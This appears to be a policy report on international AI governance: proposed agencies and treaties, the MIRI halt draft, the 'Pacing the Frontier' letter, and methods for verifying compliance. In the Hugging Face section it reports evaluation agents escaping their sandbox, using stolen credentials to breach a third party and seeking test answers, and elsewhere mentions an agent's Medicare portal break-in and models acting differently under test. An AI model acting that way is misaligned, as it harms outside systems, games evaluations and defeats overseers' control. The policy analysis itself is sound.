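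WAICO appeals to the many governments that put capacity-building ahead of safety, largely because it is easy to join and promises technology. An organisation that attracts members with useful services can add duties later, once members would lose those services by leaving. The IAEA grew in roughly this way. It began in 1957 mainly as a promoter of civilian nuclear power and gained most of its inspection work after the NPT took effect in 1970. WAICO could also remain a channel for Chinese technology and training, with China as host, main supplier and most powerful member. None of its stated aims would oblige a Chinese developer to let outsiders test a model.

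WAICO and the Western-led initiatives partly overlap. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Shanghai that WAICO could become a leading institution for global AI, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), and two months later he signed the Call for Control. Georgia has signed both the WAICO agreement and the Council of Europe's convention. Guterres attended the Shanghai ceremony and told the conference the next day that every nation needs a seat at the table. States involved in both groups could press them to use the same incident categories and tests. If their standards differed, a developer could choose whichever was easier to meet.

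### How far the nuclear comparison holds

People who want an international AI agency usually point to the IAEA, whose basic method is bookkeeping. A state declares how much nuclear material each plant holds, and inspectors measure the stock, fit seals and install cameras. They then calculate how much material is missing:

*missing = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock*

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg, ships 15 kg and ends the year with 97 kg. Then 8 kg are missing, the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

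The method would also work for chips. If a data centre starts with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000 and retires 15,000, it should have 105,000. If inspectors count only 97,000, then 8,000 are unaccounted for. But the method fails for a trained model, because a thief who copies the model leaves the original in place and the closing stock is still correct. The copy could fit on a portable drive, since a model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up two terabytes.

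Large training runs are much easier to find than copied files. Belfield estimates that a run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people. Inspectors could spot such a site in satellite images and would know from the chip makers roughly what was inside. The nuclear comparison is therefore quite good for the training stage, and AI is easier to control in one respect because fewer companies make the essential equipment.

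A limit on missing chips would be much less stable than one on missing plutonium, because physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs. Suppose each of the 8,000 missing chips does 400 trillion useful operations a second, roughly the rate of an Nvidia H100 in training. Together they would need about a year for a run of 10²⁶ operations. If better methods cut the compute needed for the same ability by two-thirds each year, then two years later the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 40 days. The agency would have to keep lowering its limit, and each time it would have to inspect more data centres that do ordinary work.

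Inspectors also can't tell from a chip count what the chips are doing. They can measure how enriched uranium is by taking a sample, but the same chips can train a medical model one week and a hacking agent the next. To tell the difference, inspectors would need records of the work or access to the model, both of which developers guard as trade secrets. Test results also depend on the method, as the safety institutes found, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

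For years the IAEA checked the nuclear material Iraq declared while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, governments wrote an additional protocol, adopted in 1997, that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared sites. Each state still has to accept it separately. An AI agency would need these powers from the beginning, because developers could train several generations of models in the time such a reform takes.

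An AI agency would also inspect different kinds of states than the IAEA does. The NPT allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons, and the IAEA mostly inspects countries that have none. Those countries accepted inspection partly in return for help with civilian nuclear power. The five nuclear powers let the IAEA into some civilian plants, but they choose which ones. In AI, the United States and China have the most to inspect, but they already have the technology and would gain little from a promise of access. An AI agency on the same terms as the IAEA would do most of its inspections in the countries with the fewest frontier developers.

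## Proposed agreements to slow, halt or share development

An agreement to slow AI development would have to start with the United States and China, which have the most frontier developers.

A worldwide limit on training runs would also demand more of governments than certification or incident reporting does. California can enforce SB 53 with one emergency office and one attorney general, and the law works even if nobody copies it. For a worldwide limit to work, governments would have to agree on how much compute is dangerous, set a limit, check it in one another's data centres, act against any state that exceeded it, and lower it as training methods improved. If they failed at any of these, careful states might hold back while others raced, which is the worst result a state can get in the two-state game. The strictest limits on developers therefore need the most collective capacity, so people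 who want a ban have at least as much reason to care about institutions as people who oppose one.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed plan for a halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty of 15 articles with a commentary. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published it in November. They want to postpone superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. They think superintelligence could plausibly cause human extinction, and argue that even a 10% chance would justify a halt.

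Their plan starts with the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The two governments would form an Executive Council, which would act only by consensus and could later admit other governments. A Coalition Technical Body, led by a director-general with a four-year term, would do the daily work, and either government could veto the body's decisions. In an emergency, the director-general could tighten the limits immediately, without a long negotiation, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

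Other states would have very little say. They could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment would take effect as soon as the Council agreed on it. In the twelve-state example, A and B would make the rules for the other ten. Scher and colleagues reply that the agreement can adapt faster if fewer states have to approve each change, and that the United States and China would dominate any deal anyway. That may be realistic, but Britain or Japan would be agreeing to rules that two other governments could change without their consent.

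The vetoes could also weaken the agreement between the two main members. A surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the Council's consensus, and the draft makes no exception for a Council member under suspicion. The United States could therefore block an inspection in Texas, and China could block one in Guizhou. Each would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies, which are expected under the draft to keep watching the other country.

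### How the limits fit together

The draft limits the number of operations developers may use to train a model and the number of chips anyone may keep outside monitored sites. The last column of this table gives the time a training run would take on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the largest cluster that could stay unmonitored.

| Operations in a training run | Rule | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed | Up to about a week |
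| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site | A week to two years |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned | More than two years |

The ban would start at a hundredth of the compute that triggers SB 53's duties. It would have stopped the Chinese company DeepSeek from training its V3 model, which took about three times the permitted amount. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

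Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They chose a low figure because they do not know where the danger begins. Inspectors can check compliance with a definite figure, but having one may not be enough to make states cooperate. The students in Magdeburg also agreed on targets, and most of them broke their pledges when they did not know where the real threshold was. The agreement would therefore need strong enforcement even if everyone accepted the figure.

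Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, members would have to move every larger cluster to a declared site or register the site where it stands. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners would keep their chips and could run existing models on them. Members would also track new chips from the factory and normally refuse to sell any to states outside the treaty.

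Like any limit based on counting chips, this one would soon stop working if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to a third of its previous level, so inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters and eventually for home computers.

The draft therefore also restricts research into better ways to train general-purpose models, ways to spread training over many sites, and improvements in AI chips. The technical body would decide which projects states must monitor and which they must ban. Each member would need a national agency to penalise banned research, so even this treaty depends on domestic law. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for officials to interview many of them.

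Restricting research is the weakest part of the plan. Millions of people know the basics of machine learning, and it would be hard to separate permitted work from banned work. A researcher who finds a way to train a medical model with less compute may have found a way to train any model with less compute. The plan's designers concede that such restrictions are "controversial and normally a bad idea", but see no other way to keep the compute limits useful.

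### Leaving the agreement, and its price

A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment before it left. The draft also lets members use sabotage or military force as a last resort against a state that is building superintelligence, whether or not it has left. These terms guard against a state preparing a large training run and starting it the day its duties end. They also make joining a much bigger decision, because a government could not leave and keep its AI industry. If the United States or China wanted to leave, only the other would be strong enough to enforce the terms.

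Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement has drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI, industry and financial markets would lose money, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspectors might leak secrets, and governments could misuse the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that there is not enough political will for the agreement today.

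The draft takes one of the five functions, establishing shared facts, for granted. It assumes leaders will act once they understand the danger, and has no procedure for convincing those who disagree. It also assumes states will enforce the rules with the sanctions, intelligence agencies and armed forces they already have. The two new bodies would take over deciding and revising, and would coordinate verification.

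The paper also sketches how governments might reach a halt in stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and some tracking of chips. They would then set up direct lines between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most dangerous systems and announce large training runs in advance. After that, they would test ways to verify limits and would negotiate a ban. States would therefore get used to sharing information before they had to halt development.

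### A call for prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, reported in its newsletter that more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates. A poll released at the same time found that about two in three American adults opposed creating superintelligence, at least until it was proven safe.

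Dean Ball, a policy analyst, objected that the statement did not explain how a ban would work. The writer Scott Alexander replied that a public consensus gives people a reason to work out the details. In the conference version of their paper, the MIRI researchers describe their draft as what such a prohibition could look like in practice. This supports Alexander only a little, because the researchers had probably begun the paper before the statement came out. Much of it describes the state of AI in August 2025.

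The statement assumes that states can already carry out all five functions. Somebody would have to determine, for example, whether scientists had reached a consensus. The UN's scientific panel could report on that, but governments could ignore its findings. Public support would be even harder to judge, because no method would measure it equally well in the United States and China. A ban with no agreed way to end it might last far longer than its supporters want, or collapse as soon as one government declared the conditions met.

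### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an accident gave the debate a concrete example. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It tested the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, after making both less likely to refuse harmful requests. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes what followed, based on OpenAI's account.

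The agents were not supposed to have access to the open internet. They found a previously unknown flaw in a server that stored copies of downloads, gained wider permissions, and reached a machine that was online. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the tasks. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they used stolen credentials and further flaws to enter Hugging Face's live systems. METR, which examined the agents' records in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It judged that they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored, while Nolan says they aimed to steal the answers.

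Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and told the police days before OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own test. OpenAI then shut down the research model, which it said it had never meant to release. A rule that applied only when a model went on sale would not have covered it. This is good evidence for people who want limits on development itself, such as Amadori of the campaign group ControlAI. A month earlier, in reply to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, he had argued that states must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not just its deployment.

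### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July, about two weeks after the attack, employees of frontier developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. They worried mainly that AI systems might soon do most AI research, and that progress would then outrun people's ability to understand or control it.

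They explained that society might need more time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Nolan's experts made the same point, and said that companies want a neutral check on whether their rivals are holding back. The breach added to the alarm, but so did research Anthropic had published in June, which argued that the world lacked the means to control the pace of AI development.

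*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the letter's list of signatories from the first day, has 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. The software developer Simon Willison later counted 1,324. Signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. By an early count based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI wrote that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and offered to help the government build the tools to do so.

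The letter shows wide support for preparing but much less for any particular agreement, and the signatories disagreed about what those tools should be. According to The Decoder, John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted developers to design them voluntarily before the government stepped in. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped they would not become sprawling or excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

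Some critics suspected the companies of wanting rules that would shut out smaller competitors, or of exaggerating the power of their products. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, replied that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. He is probably right, but sincere employees can still support a policy that benefits their employer. A better test of the companies' motives will be whether they accept checks that cost them money.

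Unusually, the letter assumes none of the five functions, because its signatories say the necessary tools do not yet exist. It does assume that the US government wants to build them.

### Limits now or tools first

Nate Soares of MIRI welcomed the letter but thought it understated the danger. He objected to the phrase about realising AI's potential because, in his view, that potential includes killing everyone. He also doubted that "security measures" or "oversight" could contain self-improving AI systems. He would have preferred the letter to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control.

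Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, agreed with much of this but defended the cautious wording, because many people who would sign a request for preparation would not sign one that said "stop". He thought a forced slowdown had been premature before the Hugging Face breach, partly because the available tools were poor. He argued that governments should build better tools now because they will have no time once they need them. Ball, who had criticised the call for prohibition, came to a similar view. By July he worked at OpenAI, and he signed the letter because he thought the world needed a plan for slowing down, even if it never had to use one.

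Suppose it takes two years to build a system that can verify a slowdown, and the first clear warning comes six months before a disaster. Governments that wait for the warning before they start building will finish 18 months after the disaster. Starting two years before the warning would avoid this, though the money would be wasted if no warning ever came. Preparing early is still the better choice unless the system is extremely expensive or harmful in itself.

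However, waiting could also make limits harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues argue that states must act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards they would have to police how people use it as well as how companies train new ones. By then, more chips will have spread around the world. A verification system designed for today's data centres may not work on the smaller clusters that, in two years, will be enough to train such a model. The case for preparing first is therefore strongest if governments start soon and keep the system up to date, and much weaker if they use preparation as a reason to put off every limit.

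Mowshowitz reports that other critics warn of "international tyranny" whenever anyone proposes groundwork for a global agreement. He dismisses them, perhaps too quickly. The letter gives nobody any power, but the MIRI draft would let two governments watch every large computer cluster and question researchers about their work. A government could use the resulting records to find dissidents or favour its own companies.

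Scher and colleagues answer that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence, which would be a worse concentration of power. That is a good reply if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away or impossible, the world would have accepted the surveillance for very little benefit. Powers that expire unless states renew them would reduce the danger, but then one state with a veto could end the inspections, as Russia did with the UN's experts on North Korea. States negotiating a treaty would have to weigh that risk against the risk of powers that last longer than they are needed.

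### Amodei's three steps

Six weeks after the letter, Amodei went further than its signatories had. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, though he expected progress to "still seem fast". He thought that even one or two extra years would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

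1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of its own employees.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on how fast unchecked progress may go.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Besides testing finished models, embedded evaluators would look at how the company trains them, check that it follows its own safety rules, and report incidents. Amodei wrote that they could check this "at the level of nuts and bolts". Similarly, the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. But those inspectors work for a government agency with legal powers, while a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can change the terms.

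Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. Nolan (2026) describes the access as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, and Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. How useful these promises are to other governments depends on whom the evaluators may tell. If evaluators had reported only to the company, Australia would not have learned of the Medicare break-in any sooner. If they report to a regulator that shares its findings, they could provide two of the five functions, shared facts and verification, at least for the companies that take part.

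The plan for democratic countries needs a government that can make and enforce decisions. Competition law usually forbids rivals from agreeing on output, and an agreement to improve products more slowly could look like a cartel. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support. He proposed that companies start with voluntary standards, because legislation takes time and evaluators could confirm that each company was following them.

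That order fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, where pacing becomes harder when firms can hide new capabilities until release. Evaluators would make hiding harder. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, endorsed the essay but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If companies did only this, customers would see a slowdown, but the companies would keep building more capable models in private and the risk of another internal test going wrong would keep growing.

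An agreement with authoritarian governments depends on the most assumptions, because it would need joint decisions and checks that rivals trust. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips away from China and stop its companies from copying American models, so that a slowdown does not let China take the lead. These measures might give the United States time to slow down safely, but they also give China a reason to distrust the offer. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

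Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published the essay, so investors and critics had reason to ask whether it was also advertising. In November he published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for AI legislation and lists Anthropic's voluntary steps to follow them. A company deserves more credit for requesting laws that would bind it than for only making promises, but the details of those laws matter more than the request.

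### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants to slow development for longer. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends badly. Its July 2026 follow-up, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes how the world could do better. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until 2040.

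*Introducing Plan A*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog, describes a plan whose central element is a joint system of AI regulation with China. In the scenario, a series of alarming new models convinces the US government that it has lost control of events. Its analysts warn that China will carry on if America slows down alone, so the two countries make an arms control deal. According to *Total research transparency would be nice*, each country can then take its time over safety without fearing that the other will cut corners.

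Plan A would allow much more than the MIRI draft. Work on aligning and controlling AI would continue, and developers would have to be open about their research. Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that many companies and countries could catch up with the leaders. The aim is to prevent anyone from gaining a monopoly on superintelligence, and to prevent any state from suddenly turning a large data centre into a secret project to build it. Even with the slowdown, Kokotajlo thinks the world economy might still double every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

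Openness and catching up could make a race more dangerous, because teams in the model of competing teams take fewer precautions when they have more rivals or are closer in capability. If catching up turned two teams at maximum enmity into four and halved the range of their capabilities, the chance of disaster would rise from 50% to 87.5%. Enmity would have to fall to an eighth of its maximum before all four chose full safety. Plan A's supporters could reply that ending the fear of monopoly would reduce enmity, and that the treaty would stop the teams from racing. But if the treaty failed, there would be more competitors than before, and they would be closer in capability.

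*AI 2040 Plan A*, a post by a supporter of stricter limits, objects that Plan A does nothing to stop or slow dangerous research. MIRI's researchers proposed a research ban to address this problem. If developers publish better training methods, a state needs fewer chips to break the deal. But open research lets outsiders spot a dangerous method early, and a ban could drive the same work into secret laboratories. Plan A is more attractive to governments that want the benefits of AI, but it depends more on someone noticing a breach in time.

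The plan assumes that alarming events will establish shared facts, and that the United States and China can then make decisions together. It also needs reliable checks on large data centres. It gives more detail on what states should do with these abilities than on how two governments that distrust each other would acquire them.

### Building advanced AI together

States could replace competing projects with one they own jointly, instead of limiting them. With no competitors, a single project would have less reason to neglect safety. Belfield's scheme includes a joint project led by the United States, and Ho and colleagues proposed one for safety research. Supporters usually cite two older organisations as models, CERN for particle physics and Intelsat for satellites.

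Twelve European states founded CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954, when particle accelerators were too expensive for most of them to build alone. Members pay roughly in proportion to their national income, but each has one vote on the governing council. CERN does no military work and must make its results public. An AI laboratory could copy the shared budget and equal votes, but its members would have to consider carefully what to publish. People can do little harm with a physics result, but anyone could use a published model to bypass the safety measures the project was set up to provide.

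Eleven countries set up Intelsat in 1964 to run a global network of communications satellites, and gave members votes in proportion to their investment. The American member began with about 61% of the votes. Important decisions needed the largest investor's share plus another 12.5 percentage points, or about 73.5% at first, so the United States could block any decision but could not make important ones alone.

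Under a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, each member's investment depended on how much it used the satellites. No member of the board could cast more than 40% of the votes. An important decision needed either four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, whatever their investment. A country with 40% of the votes could therefore block a decision under the first rule, but on a board of 24, the other governors could outvote it under the second if 21 of them agreed.

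This is a useful compromise for AI, because the United States would be unlikely to pay for most of a project that others controlled, and others would be unlikely to join one that it controlled completely. Linking votes to use would let a country gain influence as it came to rely on the shared models, but a state that could not afford to invest would still have few votes. Intelsat also did not prevent a rival, as the Soviet Union stayed out and founded its own satellite organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. A similar split would matter more for AI, because two competing projects would restart the race to develop it, whereas two satellite networks can coexist.

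The main objection to a single joint project is that it concentrates both power and risk. Whoever controlled it would have an advantage over every other government and company, and a thief or a disloyal official would need to get into only one laboratory. It would also have no competitor to notice its mistakes. But more projects mean more chances of a disaster. If five separate laboratories each had a 10% chance of causing one, and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is 41%. A joint laboratory would have to be about four times as dangerous as each of them before it made a disaster more likely.

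That calculation leaves out the danger that the project works as intended and its owners use it to dominate everyone else. Intelsat's voting rules divided control among its investors but did not protect anyone else. An AI project would need rules on who may use the most capable model and for what, and a way for members to stop the staff who run the project. Plan A's preference for many developers near the frontier responds to the same danger, but it means there are more laboratories to monitor.

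A joint project might also be slow. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, has seven members, including the United States, China, Russia and the EU. They signed the agreement in 2006 and first aimed to start the machine in 2016, but now expect research to begin in 2034. Similar delays would be an advantage for people who want to slow AI development, provided nobody outside the project was moving faster.

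For that reason, Scher and colleagues place joint development after a halt. They suggest states might lift their restrictions once they had a globally monitored project and much better safety research. A project that began earlier would have to compete with existing companies for staff, chips and results. It would also depend on states already being able to make joint decisions about a valuable and dangerous technology, and to verify that nobody was secretly building a rival. Governments would also have to ban their own developers from training competing models, which would be among the strictest national limits.

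## Checking compliance and responding to breaches

Members of a joint laboratory would want proof that nobody was training a rival model in secret. Governments that had agreed on a training limit or a testing standard would want similar proof from one another. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examine more than 20 ways to provide such proof. Their paper, from the research organisation RAND, draws on 18 expert interviews and has not gone through peer review. They conclude that states could eventually be confident of one another's compliance, but that engineers have yet to build or properly test much of the equipment this would require.

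### Dishonest companies and dishonest states

A regulator that suspects a company in its own country of a breach has a big advantage because the company does not control most of the evidence. Officials can search its offices, ask the power company for its bills and question former employees under the protection of a court.

A state that helps its developer cheat can tamper with all of this. It could put the data centre on a military base, leave the chips out of the national register, tell the power company to keep quiet and arrest any engineer who talks. Foreign inspectors therefore need evidence the host government cannot alter.

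It can also be hard to tell whether a government took part in a breach or just missed it. Baker and colleagues suggest looking at who reported it. A government should normally notice a breach on its territory before foreign inspectors do, so failing to report one could be a sign of complicity. This test seems too harsh, because OpenAI took up to 54 days to record its own agent's break-in at the Medicare portal, and an American regulator is unlikely to have known sooner. How a government behaves once inspectors ask questions is probably better evidence.

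To clear a state completely, inspectors have to establish four things:

1. The developer did the work it declared.
2. The resulting model meets the agreed rules.
3. The declared data centres did no other large jobs.
4. The state has no large data centres that it failed to declare.

A state that cheated carefully would exploit whichever of these the inspectors check least well. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a lie about the first three but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the state would hide a data centre, and the whole system would have only about a 30% chance of catching it.

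### What each method can show

*Declarations* give inspectors something to check. Owners of large chip clusters would report how many chips they have, where the chips are and what they are used for. A declaration proves nothing by itself, but requiring one makes it a breach to hide a cluster. A government that found an unlisted data centre could then establish a breach without proving what anyone had trained there.

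A *chip registry*, like the one in Belfield's chip agreement, provides a check on the declarations. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also call for such records and for checks on how buyers use the chips. New chips should be fairly easy to track from the factory, but chips already sold are harder to trace. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

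A server can also check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a signal. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in a fibre-optic cable, so if the round trip takes less than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. This could show that a chip registered in Frankfurt had not moved to Shanghai, but it could not show what the chip was being used for.

*Data-centre inspections* let officials compare the chips with the registry and look for undeclared connections. Officials can check a random sample instead of every chip. If the owner had replaced 1% of 50,000 chips with fakes and moved the real ones elsewhere, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including a fake. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often make up for technology that is not ready.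 But governments would have to let foreign officials into buildings that hold some of their most valuable secrets.

*Satellites and electricity records* can help find undeclared sites. A data centre with 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 70 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which satellites can see. A cluster of 1,000 chips draws only about 1.4 megawatts and would fit in an ordinary warehouse. Satellite images also cannot show whether a data centre trains AI or hosts websites, so Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement to other methods.

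*Power meters inside a data centre* give inspectors more information, because they can use the readings to estimate how much work the chips did and compare it with the declaration. Jobs small enough to fall within the meters' margin of error could still go unnoticed.

*Records from the chips themselves* could give the most complete evidence. Secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software. That software could log each job and sign the log with a key the owner cannot read. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions. Governments may also distrust foreign chips. In July 2025 Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

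*Network taps* avoid some of this problem. A tap is a separate device that copies the data passing between chips, and both sides can examine the tap before anyone installs it. Inspectors would check whether the copied data fit the declared job. Owners could keep their existing chips, but researchers still have to develop ways to analyze the data and find or design suitable taps.

*Interviews and protected reporting* rely on the people who do the work. Suppose each person who knows about a secret training run has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year. If 200 people know, there is an 87% chance that at least one will report it, but if only 20 know, the chance is 18%. Secret projects will need fewer people if AI systems take over more of the engineering. A state could also choose loyal staff and threaten their families, so a reporting scheme would need a safe way to contact inspectors abroad.

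States would add what their own *intelligence agencies* found. These agencies already gather information without anyone's permission, but other governments cannot easily check what they find. In 2003 the United States told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding banned weapons, but inspectors never found the stockpiles.

| Method | Secrets it could expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Few about ownership, many about use | Governments could require them now |
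| Chip registry | Who buys chips and how many | Fairly quick for new chips, slow for old ones |
| Data-centre inspections | Layout, security and possibly software | Possible now if the host agrees |
| Satellites and electricity records | Location and size of sites | Already in use |
| Power meters | Timing and size of jobs | Need new sensors and better analysis |
| Records from chips | Models, data and code if security fails | Need more secure chips |
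| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Need development and testing |
| Interviews and protected reporting | Whatever employees know | Possible now, but of uncertain effectiveness |

Developers' models, data and code are their most sensitive secrets. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors examine them using software inside sealed computers that release only a result, such as "pass" or "fail". The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

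### One training run, from notice to report

Suppose Arvonia, the imaginary country from the certification example, has joined an agreement that covers training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Its developer wants to use 50,000 chips for 100 days. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, all 50,000 can do about 1.73 × 10²⁶ operations in that time. The developer declares 1.4 × 10²⁶ for training the new model and 0.2 × 10²⁶ for running older ones, and expects the chips to be idle for the rest of the time.

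Two months before the run starts, the developer sends Arvonia's regulator the location, the chip numbers and the schedule. It also submits a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Belfield compares this to what regulators require for a nuclear power plant. The regulator approves the plan and sends an international agency the location, dates and size of the run. The code and training data stay in Arvonia.

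The agency's inspectors then visit the data centre, check 300 chips against the registry, install power meters and seal the server cabinets. If Arvonia had refused to let them in, the refusal itself could have counted as a breach of the agreement.

During the run, the developer saves a copy of the unfinished model at 1,000 points and keeps the data it used between them. The inspectors later choose ten of the segments between saved copies at random and repeat them on a separate cluster that both sides guard. If each result matches the next saved copy, the developer probably trained the model as it claimed. If it had faked a fifth of the segments, ten checks would have an 89% chance of catching at least one. The repeated work takes about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take 1,000 chips 40 days. The results may not match exactly because chips round numbers slightly differently, so the two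 sides have to agree in advance how much difference to allow.

The meters suggest that the chips did 1.67 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 0.07 × 10²⁶ more than the developer declared. The gap is only about 4% of the total, but roughly twice the compute DeepSeek used to train V3. Meters with a 5% margin of error could have missed it.

Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could respond to an unclear finding like this one with questions and a focused investigation. If doubts remained, they could demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown, or impose a partial penalty. In Arvonia, the inspectors first ask the developer, which says that a fault ruined five days of training and that engineers had to repeat the work. The inspectors then rerun one segment from the abandoned days and interview two engineers separately. The rerun and both interviews fit the developer's explanation.

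The finished model then goes through the agreed tests inside a sealed computer, which gives the inspectors only the scores. In their report, the inspectors confirm that the developer trained the model as declared, explain the gap, give the test results and say they found no other large job at the site. They cannot rule out a second data centre elsewhere in Arvonia. They also cannot promise that the model is safe, because the tests may miss a danger.

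### When compute is a poor guide

All this assumes that training a dangerous model takes thousands of chips running for several months, the scale that Baker and colleagues set out to cover. As algorithms improve, that would gradually stop being true, until a state could hide the training in a warehouse.

Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could keep developers from reaching a given level of AI capability forever. They hope that verification would give governments time to study the newest models and prepare defences before other developers could build equally capable ones. States that needed more time could restrict chip production and perhaps large experiments on new algorithms, though at considerable cost.

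Developers can also divide a training run between several sites. In 2024 the American company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on computers across three continents. The run used less than a thousandth of 10²⁶ operations, and slow connections between sites make it much harder to train a frontier model this way. Splitting a run would hide it from satellites more easily than from a registry, since ten sites with 5,000 chips each still need 50,000 chips. The rules would have to apply to the total number of chips an owner controls, and inspectors would have to look for owners hiding behind several companies.

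A bigger problem for limits on training is that developers can get better results by using a lot of compute after training, either by letting a finished model work on a task for longer or by running many copies together. About 1,200 agents took part in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, all running on models OpenAI had already trained. A limit on training compute would not have restricted how many agents OpenAI could run.

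Developers also train models further by having them attempt tasks and rewarding good attempts. The rules could count this towards the training total, but most of the computing goes into generating answers, so from outside it can look like ordinary customer use. This makes it harder for inspectors to tell whether chips are running existing models or training new ones, which is the first thing they would check under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. To close the gap, an agreement would need to cover how developers run their models as well as how they train them, which would bring inspectors much closer to customers' private data.

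### Who decides that a state has broken the rules

Inspectors can report missing chips or a failed test, but in most international bodies, governments decide whether what they found is a breach. IAEA inspectors, for example, report through the agency's director-general to a board of 35 states. On 12 June 2025, the board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran had broken its nuclear safeguards obligations.

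These decisions can take a long time. In March 2022 Australia and the Netherlands brought a case at ICAO over the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 above Ukraine in 2014. ICAO's Council did not rule against Russia until May 2025.

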